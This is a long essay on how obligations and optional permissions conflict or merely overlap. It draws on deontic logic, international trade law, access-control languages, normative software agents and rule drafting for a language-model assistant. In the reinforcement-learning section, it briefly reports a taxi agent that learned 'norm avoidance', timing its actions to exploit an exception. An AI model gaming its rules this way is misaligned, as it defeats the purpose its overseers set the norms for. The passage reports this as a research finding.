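The limit of one permission at a time matters when permissions do not combine. Olszewski and colleagues give the example of Alice, who may drink and may drive but may not do both. If she has to drive, the permission to drink combines with that obligation, and drinking and driving becomes strongly permitted. If we add the ban on drinking and driving, her obligations rule out the drink she is explicitly permitted to have, as with the dinner guest. Makinson and van der Torre say that such a set of norms is not cross-coherent. Their test for cross-coherence builds on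 von Wright's account of consistent norms.

For true conflicts, Olszewski and colleagues define an "obligation with exceptions", under which an act is obligatory if the obligations yield it and there is no strong permission to omit it. If one norm forbids parking and another permits it at weekends, one has to refrain from parking on Monday but not on Saturday. A permission therefore always prevails over an obligation about the same act, regardless of which is later or more important.

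This definition works badly with inheritance. Suppose the brother must help cook and must feed the cat, and the sister also permits him not to help. In the eight versions of the logic that include inheritance, one can argue as follows:

1. The obligation yields "he helps", so by inheritance it yields "he helps or leaves the cat unfed".
2. The permission yields "he does not help".
3. Together these yield "he leaves the cat unfed".

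So he has strong permission not to feed the cat, and the duty to feed it disappears along with the duty to help. The other eight versions block step 1, but in them a duty to cook vegetables does not imply a duty to cook. Using the definition requires giving up or restricting inheritance.

Audun Stolpe's account, as Governatori and colleagues summarise it, starts from derogation, the partial repeal of a norm. An act is exempt if the code forbids it but would no longer forbid it once whatever clashes with an explicit permission was removed. When the sister requires help and also permits her brother to decline, declining is exempt. In the original example nothing is exempt, because the duty to cook vegetables never required him to help. Stolpe's definition therefore distinguishes an option that removes part of a duty from one that only overlaps with it.

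### Norms as default rules

In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) write each obligation and permission as a default rule with its own constraints. Earlier work in input/output logic used one fixed set of constraints for all obligations. In their example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes used in Jewish prayer, unless it is night. The exception for night applies only to this rule.

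Every obligation in their system also counts as a permission. One applies as many of the rules as possible without contradiction, once for the obligations and once for the permissions, and accepts whatever appears in at least one of the resulting extensions. In the kitchen example, the obligations yield only that the brother cooks vegetables. The permissions have two extensions. He cooks vegetables in both but helps in only one, so he may choose whether to help. Unlike strong permission in input/output logic, this method can combine several permissions, so if Alice may drink and may drive, she may do both unless a rule explicitly forbids it.

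If the sister requires her brother to help and also makes helping optional, the basic system yields both that he must help and that he may decline, since obligations and permissions have separate extensions. Piazza and Sabatini prove that whenever one adds norms, each old extension survives as part of a new one, so a permission added later cannot cancel an obligation. They allow for extra rules to resolve particular conflicts. One can also write the exception into the obligation, as in "Help cook on Monday unless it is morning." But her brother would first have to decide that she meant her second remark as an exception to the first.

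## Choosing whether the stricter norm should win

If a sister tells her brother both "You must help cook" and "Helping cook is optional", and he cannot tell which remark she meant to prevail, the safe choice is to help. He then does what the first remark requires without violating the second, because nobody has to use a permission. If he stays away, he may be breaking a duty. The example suggests a general rule that an obligation should prevail whenever it conflicts with an option.

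The rule that the stricter norm wins doesn't depend on dates, ranks or guesses about what the speaker intended, so two people who apply it to the same norms should reach the same result. Someone who can fulfil all their obligations together will also never violate a norm by following this rule. No rule that sometimes lets the discretionary permission prevail can guarantee this.

### The narrow definition of conflict

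International lawyers often reach the same result through their definition of a conflict. In 1953, the British lawyer Wilfred Jenks wrote that two treaties conflict when a state that has signed both cannot meet its obligations under both at once. As Lea Wisken points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should we call a lawyer?* (2015), rights and exemptions cannot cause such a conflict, because a state can forgo them without breaking the law.

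How conflict is defined affects how cases are decided. If two norms do not conflict, both apply in full, and a state has to do whatever the obligation requires. A permission to do otherwise then has no effect, even though nobody has argued that the obligation is more important. "You must help cook" and "Helping cook is optional" conflict, but Jenks would have found no conflict because the brother can comply with both by helping.

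Vranes (2006), in *The Definition of ‘Norm Conflict’ in International Law and Legal Theory*, objects that the narrow definition prevents lawyers from asking which norm the parties meant to prevail. *Lex posterior* and *lex specialis* apply only to norms that conflict. If a permission cannot conflict with an obligation, it can never prevail as the later or more specific norm, even if the parties agreed on it to create an exception. One of his examples is a permission in an environmental treaty to restrict trade. Wisken describes a dispute in which the European Union relied on the Cartagena Protocol to justify restricting imports of genetically modified products, and the United States accused it of evading its trade obligations. Under Jenks's definition, the norms did not conflict, because the EU could have admitted the products.

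Vranes proposes instead to use the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's "test of violation", under which two norms conflict if obeying or applying one necessarily or possibly violates the other. The test has to consider each norm in turn. A brother who obeys "You must help cook" does not violate his permission to decline. But if he uses the permission, he violates the obligation, so the two norms conflict.

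The word "possibly" must be interpreted carefully when two acts only overlap. A brother who has to cook vegetables and declines to help might also cook nothing, but the permission does not lead to this violation, since he could have cooked vegetables by himself. The test gives the right answer if one asks whether he can use each half of the option without violating the obligation, which amounts to checking whether the two norms are consistent.

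Another, more general reason to reject the narrow definition comes from *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict*, where Hill argues that norms conflict when one interferes with the intended functioning of another, whether or not anyone can obey both. The function of an option is to leave someone a choice, so a duty that takes the choice away interferes with that function even if everybody complies with every norm.

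### Indonesia's car taxes

The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes between its members through panels of experts. In *Indonesia – Certain Measures Affecting the Automotive Industry* (1998), a WTO panel had to decide what happens when a government claims that one agreement gives it the right to do something another agreement forbids.

Indonesia wanted to build up its own car industry. From 1996, it charged a luxury sales tax of 35% on passenger cars with engines above 1,600cc and 20% on smaller ones, but nothing on "National Cars". To qualify, a car needed 20% local content by the end of the first year and 60% by the end of the third. The European Communities, Japan and the United States complained. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids governments from taxing imports more heavily than similar domestic products.

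Indonesia replied that its tax breaks were subsidies, and that a separate agreement on subsidies explicitly authorised them unless they caused serious prejudice to other members' products. It could comply with the tax rule only by giving up this right. Indonesia could also rely on a clause in the WTO's *Multilateral Agreements on Trade in Goods*, which says that if a provision of the GATT conflicts with a provision of another agreement on goods, the other agreement prevails to the extent of the conflict. Much therefore depended on what counted as a conflict.

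The panel started from a presumption against conflict, citing Jenks. In its view, two treaties conflict only if they have the same parties, cover the same subject matter and impose mutually exclusive obligations. Indonesia had invoked a wider test from an earlier case about bananas, under which there is also a conflict if one agreement explicitly authorises what another prohibits. The panel assumed for the sake of argument that this test was correct, but still found no conflict over the taxes, because even if the subsidies agreement authorised subsidies, it did not authorise discriminatory taxes on products. The GATT expressly allows a government to tax all cars equally and use the proceeds to subsidise domestic manufacturers.

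A government can obey the ban on discriminatory taxes whether or not it subsidises its car makers, so the ban is compatible with the option to subsidise, but the government cannot subsidise them through a discriminatory tax. Similarly, a ban on cooking vegetables still leaves the brother the option to help cook. The panel's result was right on either definition of conflict. According to the WTO's summary of the case, the panel also ruled against Indonesia under the subsidies agreement, finding that the 1996 exemptions had caused serious prejudice to European imports by undercutting their prices.

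The narrow definition of conflict would have mattered if the permission had been more specific. At a conference in Havana in the 1940s, the drafters of the tax rule rejected a Cuban proposal to let governments exempt domestic products from internal taxes as an indirect subsidy. If the later subsidies agreement had included such a clause, Indonesia could still have complied with both agreements by taxing all cars equally, so there would have been no conflict under the narrow definition. The conflict clause would not have applied, the exemption would have remained illegal, and nobody could ever have used the new permission. This result is hard to reconcile with another principle the panel cited, that interpreters must give every provision of a treaty some meaning.

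### Looking beyond the texts

In *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law*, Yip (2024) argues that the narrow and wide definitions both mistakenly identify conflicts by comparing the texts of norms. One of Yip's examples is a country that unlawfully occupies another. The law on when states may go to war forbids the occupier to use force there, but the law on how they must behave in war requires it to maintain public order, which may take force. An occupier that uses force to keep order obeys one norm and violates the other, so even the narrow definition implies a conflict. Yet lawyers hardly ever describe it as one, and say instead that an unlawful occupier who also fails to keep order has broken the law twice.

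Yip's explanation is that the two bodies of law have compatible aims, one to prevent wars and the other to limit the damage wars do. On this view, norms conflict only if people who consider them in context find that they should not coexist with the same force. A simpler explanation for this example is that the occupier can comply with both norms by leaving. The duty to keep order applies to it only because it is already there in breach of the other norm.

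In another of Yip's examples, the law on the conduct of war permits even an aggressor to use force in certain ways, although the aggressor should not be fighting at all. The permission means only that this body of law does not forbid the act. It is not meant to override the ban on aggression, so the stricter norm governs and the permission still holds. Similarly, if the sister tells her brother that he need not help as far as she is concerned, but he has promised their mother that he will, he has to help.

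Yip also separates whether norms conflict from how to resolve the conflict, and thinks that Vranes conflates the two questions. Suppose one treaty requires a copyright of fifty years for works of art and another requires forty years for scientific data from space. Both apply to a photograph of a galaxy. If both treaties aim to encourage artists, they prescribe different means to the same end, and the later date or narrower scope of one treaty is evidence of which the parties meant to prevail. If one aims to encourage artists and the other to advance space exploration, the parties may not have intended any particular relation between the two. In that case, *lex posterior* and *lex specialis* cannot help identify their intention, and the parties have to settle the matter politically.

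This is a fair warning against assuming that dates can settle a conflict. It doesn't support the stricter norm, though, because a norm's strictness is no better evidence of what anyone intended than its date. Yip's definition also has a drawback. Whether two norms "should" coexist is a question of policy, so people who disagree about the policy will disagree about whether the norms conflict at all. It seems better to say that norms conflict when they can't both hold, and to consider their purposes when choosing which one to give up.

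### Conflict settings in policy languages

A program that controls access to files must answer each request without referring it to a panel, so the languages for writing its rules have explicit settings for resolving conflicts between rules.

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) expresses what people may do with digital content such as songs and photographs. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published it as a recommendation in 2018. In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, the author of a policy can choose among three settings:

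- `perm`: permissions override conflicting prohibitions.
- `prohibit`: prohibitions override conflicting permissions.
- `invalid`: any conflict makes the whole policy void. This is the default.

If someone merges two policies with different settings and their rules conflict, the result is also void. The default leaves the people who wrote the rules to resolve the conflict, so it is neither strict nor lenient.

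W3C illustrates the first setting, `perm`, with two policies for the same file. One permits people to use it, and the other permits them to display it but forbids them to print it. Printing is a way of using the file, and both policies are set to `perm`, so people may print it despite the explicit ban. In the calculus of Olson and colleagues, the two rules would not conflict, and the ban would still apply. They conflict in the W3C example because permission to do something there also covers narrower acts. Since `perm` favours permissions, it then cancels the more specific rule, which its author probably added for a reason.

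The eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML), from the standards organisation OASIS, works in a similar way. Each rule has one of two effects, Permit or Deny, and a "combining algorithm" turns the results of several rules into one decision:

- Deny-overrides: if any rule yields Deny, the decision is Deny.
- Permit-overrides: if any rule yields Permit, the decision is Permit.
- First-applicable: the first rule in the list that applies to the request decides.

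ITU's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024) also lists deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny, which fix the answer for requests that no rule covers.

All these settings concern conflicts between permissions and prohibitions. Neither language has a setting for an obligation that overlaps with an option. XACML does have "obligations", but these are operations that the program should carry out when it enforces a decision, such as recording the decision in a log.

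One can still apply the settings to obligations by treating them as prohibitions on omitting an act. "You must help cook" becomes Deny for not helping, and the sister's permission to decline becomes Permit for not helping. Deny-overrides then enforces the stricter norm, so the brother has to help, while permit-overrides lets him decline.

The kitchen example with vegetables has a different result. "You must cook vegetables" becomes a Deny rule against cooking no vegetables. A brother who asks whether he may cook the vegetables alone, without his sister, is still asking to cook vegetables, so the rule does not apply and he may do this even under deny-overrides. A program could make him cook with her only if it wrongly took the duty to cover every way of cooking vegetables.

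### When strictness gains nothing

The argument for playing safe therefore fails when two acts merely overlap. A brother violates neither of his sister's remarks whether he helps cook vegetables or cooks them alone, so the premise that one should avoid violations gives no reason to prefer either act.

Insisting that he must nevertheless help with the vegetables doesn't get any more vegetables cooked. It only takes away the choice that the sister explicitly gave him and exposes him to blame if he roasts carrots by himself, even though he has then done everything she required.

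A defender of strictness might reply that a brother who declines to help is more likely to forget the vegetables. That may be true of some brothers, just as Professor Procrastinate was unlikely to write his review. This is a reason to remind him about the vegetables, or for the sister to withdraw the option, but it does not show that her words already require him to help.

### Weighing the two mistakes

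In a true conflict, either choice can be a mistake. Suppose the sister wrote both "You must help cook on Monday" and "Helping cook in the morning is optional" on an undated note, and her brother would rather stay in bed. He might stay there when she needed him, or get up when he was free not to.

Let p be the probability that the obligation holds on Monday morning. Let H be the harm done if he stays away when he was required to help, and V the value of what he loses if he helps only because he wrongly thinks he has to. The expected costs are:

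- if he treats helping as optional and stays away: p × H
- if he treats helping as obligatory and helps: (1 − p) × V

The strict reading has the lower expected cost when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × V, or equivalently when p is greater than V / (V + H). The following numbers are purely illustrative, with p = 0.3 and costs in arbitrary units:

| | Dinner for two | Dinner for twelve |
|---|---|---|
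| Harm if he wrongly stays away (H) | 2 | 40 |
| Loss if he wrongly thinks he must help (V) | 4 | 4 |
| Expected cost of staying away | 0.6 | 12 |
| Expected cost of helping | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Helping is better if p is above | 0.67 | 0.09 |

In both cases, he thinks it unlikely that his sister requires his help. With one other person to feed, he should stay in bed, but with twelve guests coming, he should get up. If he can phone her and the call has a disutility of 1, he should call before the large dinner, since 1 is less than 2.8. It isn't worth waking her before the small one.

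When the acts only overlap, H is zero as long as he cooks the vegetables another way. The threshold is then V / V, or 1, so no amount of doubt about what she meant makes the strict reading the better choice.

The simpler rules leave out parts of the formula. The strict rule doesn't use p, so it makes him get up even if he is almost certain that she meant to let him sleep. Giving precedence to the later norm amounts to setting p at 0 or 1 according to the date, and it leaves out how bad each mistake would be. A ranking between the rules can account for both, but only if the person who sets it has considered them.

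The case for the obligation is stronger when the harm could be severe or irreversible, when it could fall on people who had no say, or when the agent has no way to ask. It is also stronger when the permission meant only that one set of rules, such as the law of war, did not forbid the omission.

The case for the option is stronger if its author wrote it as an exception to that very obligation, in which case p is low and the permission would be useless if the obligation won. It is also stronger if the choice protects something important, such as a patient's freedom to refuse treatment, or if other people have relied on it, as when the brother has agreed to work on Monday morning because he believed he was free. The small losses from a strict reading also add up if the same conflict recurs every week, and the person who imposes that reading may not notice them, because unused freedoms, unlike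 missed duties, don't usually lead to complaints.

The comparison is meant for cases where it is unclear which norm holds. If the sister has made it clear that her brother may stay in bed, he has no duty to get up, even if twelve guests are coming and his help would be worth far more than his sleep. His freedom to decline covers cases where helping would be better. She can use the same figures beforehand to decide whether to give him the option.

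## Building norm conflict rules into a software agent

A program that handles personal information often has to act on what its users have already told it, without asking them to clarify, even when their remarks seem to conflict. Olson and colleagues describe such a program, SocialBot, in their 2026 paper. It chats with people on Microsoft Teams, stores which foods, drinks and academic subjects they like, and passes this on to other users who ask. Users can tell it in English who may learn what.

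### From a sentence to a norm frame

SocialBot does not store medical records, but Olson and colleagues explain its rules with the example of Karli, who gives a program instructions about hers. One of them is "You may share my prescriptions with my husband." The program represents this as a norm frame, a small set of formal statements that specify:

- the context: someone is Karli's husband
- the behaviour: an act reveals a prescription, the prescription is Karli's, the program is the sender and the husband is the recipient
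- the evaluation: optional

A time stamp records when she said it, and the program keeps her norms apart from those of other users.

Because the frame lists the features of an act separately, the program can often work out which acts are narrower than others. To test whether act A is the same as or narrower than act B, it takes an arbitrary act with all the features of A and tries to prove that this act has all the features of B. Revealing Karli's prescription to her husband is narrower than revealing it to someone, because its description has the same features and one more. The program still needs background knowledge to connect prescriptions with medical records, but DDIC needs such knowledge for every link between acts.

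The frame classifies "You may" as optional, although it is only a one-sided permission, which permits an act without also permitting its omission. This causes no problems in SocialBot because SocialBot never checks whether it may stay silent.

### Checking a plan

When a user called Jan asks "What does Karli like?", SocialBot has a plan for answering, but it first goes through four conditions:

1. It collects the facts of the conversation.
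2. It confirms that Jan has asked about Karli's preferences.
3. It looks up what Karli likes and finds "artificial intelligence". If it found nothing, it would reply "I don't know."
4. It checks whether Karli's norms allow it to share this preference with Jan. If they don't, it replies "Sorry I can't say."

Only the last condition concerns norms, and a developer could add it to any planning program that checks conditions before it acts. The order of the conditions weakens privacy. SocialBot refuses only after it has found something to share, so Jan can infer from a refusal that Karli has mentioned something she likes. Giving the same reply whether SocialBot refuses or finds nothing to share would avoid this.

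### Forbidding or allowing by default

If Karli has said nothing relevant to an act, DDIC does not settle whether the act is permissible, but a program about to answer Jan needs a yes or a no. Olson and colleagues offer two defaults. Under prohibitive closure, which SocialBot uses, an act is impermissible unless the program can prove that it is permissible. Under permissive closure, an act is permissible unless the program can prove that it is impermissible. They recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and permissive closure for simple ones, such as walking or sitting.

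If a program's list of norms is incomplete, it will withhold some harmless facts if it forbids disclosure by default, and reveal secrets that nobody thought to protect if it allows disclosure by default. With personal information, withholding is the easier mistake to correct, because Karli can add a permission later but can't make Jan forget what the program has already revealed.

### Inference Rule 1 and its exceptions

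SocialBot's fourth condition relies on what Olson and colleagues call Inference Rule 1. An act is permissible in given circumstances if the user has stated a permission that applies there, the act is the same as the permitted one or narrower, and no prohibition defeats the permission. Both obligations and options count as permissions. A prohibition that applies in the same circumstances defeats a permission in two cases:

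- Exception 1.1: the prohibition is later than the permission, and it forbids the permitted act or a broader one.
- Exception 1.2: the prohibition covers the act in question, but what it forbids is neither the permitted act nor a broader one. Its date does not matter.

The table lists Karli's instructions as her family grows. The first three rows come from the paper's opening story, and in the last row she repeats her original ban.

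| Karli says, in this order | May the program tell her husband about her prescriptions? | May it tell her children about her health conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not share my medical records." | no | no |
| "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." | yes | no |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children." | yes | yes |
| "Do not share my medical records." | no | no |

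In the second row, exception 1.1 does not apply because the ban is earlier than the permission, and exception 1.2 does not apply because the ban is broader. In the last row, the new ban is later and broader, and exception 1.1 defeats everything she had allowed. Her children will no longer hear about her health, even if she was thinking only of her employer when she repeated the ban.

Under Exception 1.2, a narrow ban survives a later, broader permission. Suppose Karli says "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" and, months later, "You may share my medical records." The program may now tell her husband about an operation, but still not about her prescriptions. To lift the ban, she has to give a permission at least as narrow as the ban.

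### Overlaps with prohibitions

Exception 1.2 also settles partial overlaps, such as the earlier case of "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband". Neither act is broader than the other, so the exception defeats the permission whenever sharing a record would upset Karli's husband (Theorem 4 of the 2026 paper). The same result would hold if Karli had said that the program must share her records.

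She can still make an exception by naming the act that falls under both norms. If she later says "You may tell my husband about my operation even if it upsets him", the earlier prohibition is broader than this permission and so does not defeat it.

The result depends on how much information the program has about her husband. The prohibition covers an act only if the program can prove that the act would upset him. If it has no information either way, the permission stands and the program shares the record. Forbidding by default doesn't prevent this, because the default applies only when there is no permission.

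*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents a logic for agents with incomplete information that could be used to write a more cautious norm. The logic distinguishes what an agent believes from what it considers possible. If a self-driving car is unsure whether a cyclist is to its right, it may move right under a norm that forbids this only when it believes a cyclist is there. It has to stay where it is if the norm forbids moving right whenever it considers a cyclist possible. Karli could similarly say, "Do not share my records if you can't rule out that it will upset my husband."

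### Permissions that pass down

Rule 1 extends permissions to narrower acts, so it supports stronger inferences than a possible-worlds semantics would, as Olson and colleagues remark. If Karli tells the program "You may share my medical records", Rule 1 permits it to send them to her neighbour, even if it sends them to her doctor in every ideal world where it shares them.

The agent needs some inference of this kind because whatever it does is narrower than the act Karli mentioned. It always shares a record at a particular time, in particular words and with a particular person. If her permissions never extended to narrower acts, the agent could never use them. Unlike unrestricted free choice permission, Rule 1 does not make everything permissible, because it never extends a permission to a broader act.

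The disadvantage is that Karli has to foresee what she wants to exclude. Once she gives a broad permission, the default no longer protects her records, and the program may send them to her employer unless she has forbidden it.

### The experiment

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues. In each dialogue, one user mentions two things they like and states two norms, and another user then asks about their preferences. The dialogues cover every combination of norm conflict, preference and question that the researchers considered, but only one type of action, sharing a preference. They labelled the correct reply to each dialogue by hand, and SocialBot gave that reply every time.

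The baseline for this result is random guessing among five possible replies, which would almost never get every case right. That is a very weak baseline for a program that follows fixed rules, but the result does show that the whole process works on these sentences, from translating the English to applying Rule 1 and choosing a reply.

It is weaker evidence that the rules capture what people mean. In dialogue 766, a user called Plato says that he likes juice and soda, then "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and then "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the reply labeled correct is "I can't say." This agrees with Theorem 4, since the two norms overlap only in telling Socrates about juice. But many people would take the permission as an exception to the prohibition, because Plato gave it straight afterward. Finding out how people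 understand the two instructions would require asking people who had not designed the rules.

The dialogues also contain at most two norms, and they do not test the rules for allowing by default. Olson and colleagues were still collecting conversations with real users when they published the paper.

### Checks and motives

If Karli says "You must share my health conditions with my children," but the children never ask, a program built like SocialBot will never tell them. Olson and colleagues use norms as "guard rails, rather than motivators", so the program checks the norms only after something else, such as a question, has prompted a plan. The obligation Karli imposes makes it permissible to answer her children but doesn't prompt the program to contact them.

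A program that only checks whether an act is allowed can safely merge obligations and options. But it then cannot detect a conflict between the two, or work out that a brother who declines to help still has to cook vegetables. Olson and colleagues list as a limitation that the formalism they use does not consider how obligations and discretionary norms interact.

In an older design, described in *NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman 2003), obligations "motivate a normative agent to act", while prohibitions restrict the agent and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. Kollingbaum and Norman applied the design to automated business contracts, where an agent has to deliver the goods as well as obey prohibitions.

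### What an agent needs in order to take the initiative

An agent that acts on its own initiative must determine both whether an act is required and whether it is allowed. These need separate rules because requirements extend to broader acts, while the permissions in Rule 1 extend to narrower ones. If the agent treated a duty as covering every narrower act, it would phone, email and write to Karli's children.

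The agent also has to choose among the ways of fulfilling a duty. Suppose Karli has said that it must share her health conditions with her children, that phoning the house is optional, and that it must not upset her husband. It could proceed as follows:

1. Find the duties that apply and that it has not yet fulfilled. Here, it still has to tell the children.
2. List the ways of fulfilling them, such as phoning the house, sending an email or posting a letter.
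3. Remove the ways that are not allowed. If a call would upset the husband, this rules out phoning.
4. Choose among the rest by cost, speed or Karli's known preferences. Her remark that phoning is optional does not add or remove anything.
5. Record that it has fulfilled the duty, so that it does not tell the children again every morning.

If step 3 leaves no way to comply, or only a way that a norm makes optional, the norms truly conflict, and the agent should ask Karli or apply a rule of precedence. The agent also needs a deadline for each duty, because without one it could always put off acting and never violate the duty.

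Step 3 need not remove a whole plan. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues describe a flood plan that isolates an area, evacuates its people to a second area, and sends in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the emergency services to come from nearby. Some earlier designs would discard plans that might break a norm, or replace the agent's goals with the goal of fulfilling norms. Meneguzzi and colleagues keep the plan but restrict which areas the agent can use in it, so the agent can still choose among the safe ones.

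Engesser and Ciabattoni motivate an agent to follow obligations by attaching a penalty to each violation. The agent then chooses the decision with the lowest total penalty. In their example, an emergency vehicle approaches a car from behind. The car incurs a penalty of 1 if it fails to move right, and 2 if it moves right when a cyclist is there. If the car does not know whether there is a cyclist, it assumes the worst case, that there is one, and stays where it is.

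The kitchen example also fits this scheme. If the brother's failure to cook vegetables carries a penalty of 1, roasting carrots alone and helping his sister roast them each have a penalty of 0, while reading the newspaper has a penalty of 1. An agent in his place would cook, but the norms would not determine whether it cooked alone or helped the sister. However, Engesser and Ciabattoni define permission as the absence of a prohibition, so their list of norms cannot include options. If the sister exempted her brother from a duty, someone would have to write the exemption into the conditions of that duty.

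### Resolving conflicts by colouring a graph

Other designs resolve conflicts before the agent starts work. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) represents each norm as a point and draws a line between any two norms that conflict. A program then colours the points so that no two conflicting norms share a colour. It scores each colour, for example by how often its norms outrank those they conflict with, and keeps the norms of the best colour.

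A more advanced version also keeps the other norms, but in a reduced form. If an agent has to work from nine to five and take lunch from twelve to one, it keeps the duty to work except from twelve to one.

Joyce states that a permission can generally override an obligation. For example, an employee called Andy has to go to work every weekday but may take a day off if he has requested it. Joyce's graph has no line connecting these two norms, because the permission takes precedence whenever it applies. But Andy cannot go to work and take the same day off, so the norms conflict on that day. The graph would also have no line between the duty to cook vegetables and the option to help cook, which do not conflict. An agent therefore can't tell from the graph whether an option cancels a duty or merely overlaps with it.

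Applying "permissions override obligations" to every pair would not help, because a brother who had to spend the morning at the library could then stay away if he was allowed to help cook. The graph also leaves out conflicts that arise only among three or more norms, since each line joins only two.

Joyce tested the methods on random graphs of 16 norms, mainly by counting how many norms each method kept. The basic method kept more norms than a method that dropped conflicting norms at random. But the points in a random graph don't represent particular norms, so the tests cannot show whether the program would handle an obligation and an option correctly. The printed formula for the *lex posterior* score also mistakenly favours earlier norms over later ones, so it needs correcting before use.

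### Learning to avoid violations

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, specifies that a permission to omit p in circumstances q defeats an obligation to do p when q is the case. For example, if the brother must help cook but may stay away when he has a cold, he commits no violation by staying in bed when he has a cold. Alcaraz mentions a rival reading on which he would still commit a violation.

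This definition also gives the right result for the sister's original remarks. Her option includes permission not to help, which would defeat a duty to help. It does not include permission not to cook vegetables, so the duty to cook them remains.

Alcaraz's agent learns by trial and error. After each action, it receives a reward for progress on its task and a separate penalty of −1 for each norm it has violated. Another component identifies the violations by combining arguments its designers wrote for interested parties, such as a taxi company and the police. The agent learns to estimate how much reward and how many violations will follow from each action. It chooses the action with the fewest expected violations and breaks ties by picking the one with the highest expected reward.

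In one of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting for a self-driving taxi in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Taxis may usually stop on the road, but not when there is a parking space nearby, as there is here.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violation score |
|---|---|---|
| stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

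The first step leaves only 30 and 50 km/h, and the taxi drives at 50 because the reward is higher. The same two steps would let an agent choose how to fulfil a duty. Cooking vegetables alone and helping to cook them would both have a violation score of 0, so the agent would choose the one with the higher reward.

The taxi experiments do not test this, because their three norms are all prohibitions, against driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. In a simulated town, the agent learned to deliver its passenger without violating any of them. In one version, it also learned to wait until evening, when an exception allowed it to drive faster. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and proposes ways to discourage it. Duties with exceptions could lead to the same behaviour. For example, an agent that had to tell Karli's children about her health unless they were asleep might learn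 to wait until bedtime to avoid telling them.

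## Writing and testing overlapping rules for a language-model assistant

SocialBot turns each instruction into a formal frame and applies a fixed rule to it, whereas an assistant built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, works directly from the sentences. Its developer usually writes the rules in plain English and places them before every conversation. No proof guarantees that the model will draw the right conclusions from them, so the developer has to word the rules carefully and test how the assistant applies them.

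### Sources and links

Suppose a chain of pharmacies has an assistant on its website, and its developer writes two rules:

- "Answers about medicines must name a source."
- "Links are optional."

The assistant must name a source and may choose whether to include a link. When a customer asks how many ibuprofen tablets an adult can take in a day, it can name the package leaflet with or without linking to a copy. It can also send links unrelated to sources, such as a map of the chain's branches. Naming a source and including a link therefore overlap only partly. The rules pass the consistency test because the assistant can fulfil the duty with or without a link.

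An assistant can get this wrong in two ways. It may think the duty to name a source requires a link, and if it has only a printed leaflet to rely on, it might then refuse to answer or invent a web address. Or it may conclude from "Links are optional" that it can leave out the source as well, which gives the customer a dose and no way to check it.

The two rules are compatible only if the assistant can name a source without linking to it. If the website could show sources only as links, the rules would conflict, as they did in the kitchen with one stove. Adding another rule could also create a conflict. Suppose the developer adds "Customers must be able to open every source from the chat." By itself, this rule leaves links optional, because the assistant could name no sources at all. Together with the duty to name a source, it makes links obligatory in every answer about medicines.

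"Links are optional" also doesn't specify which links the developer means. The assistant could name the leaflet in words and link only to the map, so the two rules alone don't establish that it may link to the leaflet. The developer can make this permission explicit by writing "A link to the source is optional."

### When the chat is casual

The developer now adds a third rule: "Naming sources is optional in casual chat." A customer joking with the assistant about a friend's wedding asks whether a glass of champagne would matter while taking antibiotics. The assistant has a duty to name a source because the answer is about a medicine, but the new rule makes this optional because the chat is casual. There is a true conflict whenever casual chat turns to medicines, because both rules concern the same act and the assistant cannot leave out the source without breaching its duty.

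The traditional principles of precedence don't resolve it. Neither rule is more specific, since many questions about medicines are serious and most casual chat is about other things. Neither outranks the other, because the same developer wrote both, and neither is later, because the assistant receives them together. DDIC would leave the duty unsettled here, too.

The developer therefore has to decide which rule takes priority and tell the assistant. The stricter rule has more in its favour here, because a drug interaction is just as dangerous when the customer asks about it jokingly, and naming the leaflet takes only a few words.

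Adding a general clause such as "If rules conflict, follow the stricter one" would be risky, because an assistant that wrongly treats the first two rules as conflicting would then start requiring links. Naming the two rules that do conflict avoids this.

### Drafting the rules

The developer can remove most of these difficulties in six steps:

1. Decide whether each duty covers every case or only some case. "Answers about medicines must name a source" probably means every answer, but a customer who asks about ibuprofen and paracetamol may get one source for both or one for each. "Every answer" and "at least one source for each medicine" make this explicit.
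2. Separate the act from the circumstances. Here the act is naming a source, and the circumstances are that the answer gives information about a medicine. A question about when the pharmacy counter opens then falls outside the rule. "Casual chat" is harder to define, so it is better not to let anything important depend on it.
3. State both halves of an option. "You may include a link" is only a one-sided permission. "You may or may not include a link" covers both halves, although the phrase can also express uncertainty, as in "It may or may not rain." "You may include a link or leave it out" has neither problem.
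4. Check all the rules together against what the software can do, as with the clickable references.
5. State which rule wins wherever two rules issued together truly conflict.
6. Add an example close to the boundary, such as an answer that complies by naming the leaflet without a link.

The revised rules might be:

- "Every answer that gives information about a medicine must name at least one source for each medicine. This also applies in casual chat."
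- "You may link to a source or name it only in words."
- "In casual chat about anything else, you may name sources or leave them out."

The words "about anything else" already remove the conflict, because the first and third rules no longer apply to the same answer. The sentence about casual chat in the first rule is logically redundant, but it saves the assistant from working out what to do from two rules.

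### Requirements and defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) faces the same problem on a much larger scale in the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarize further updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and the summaries include no change to the levels.

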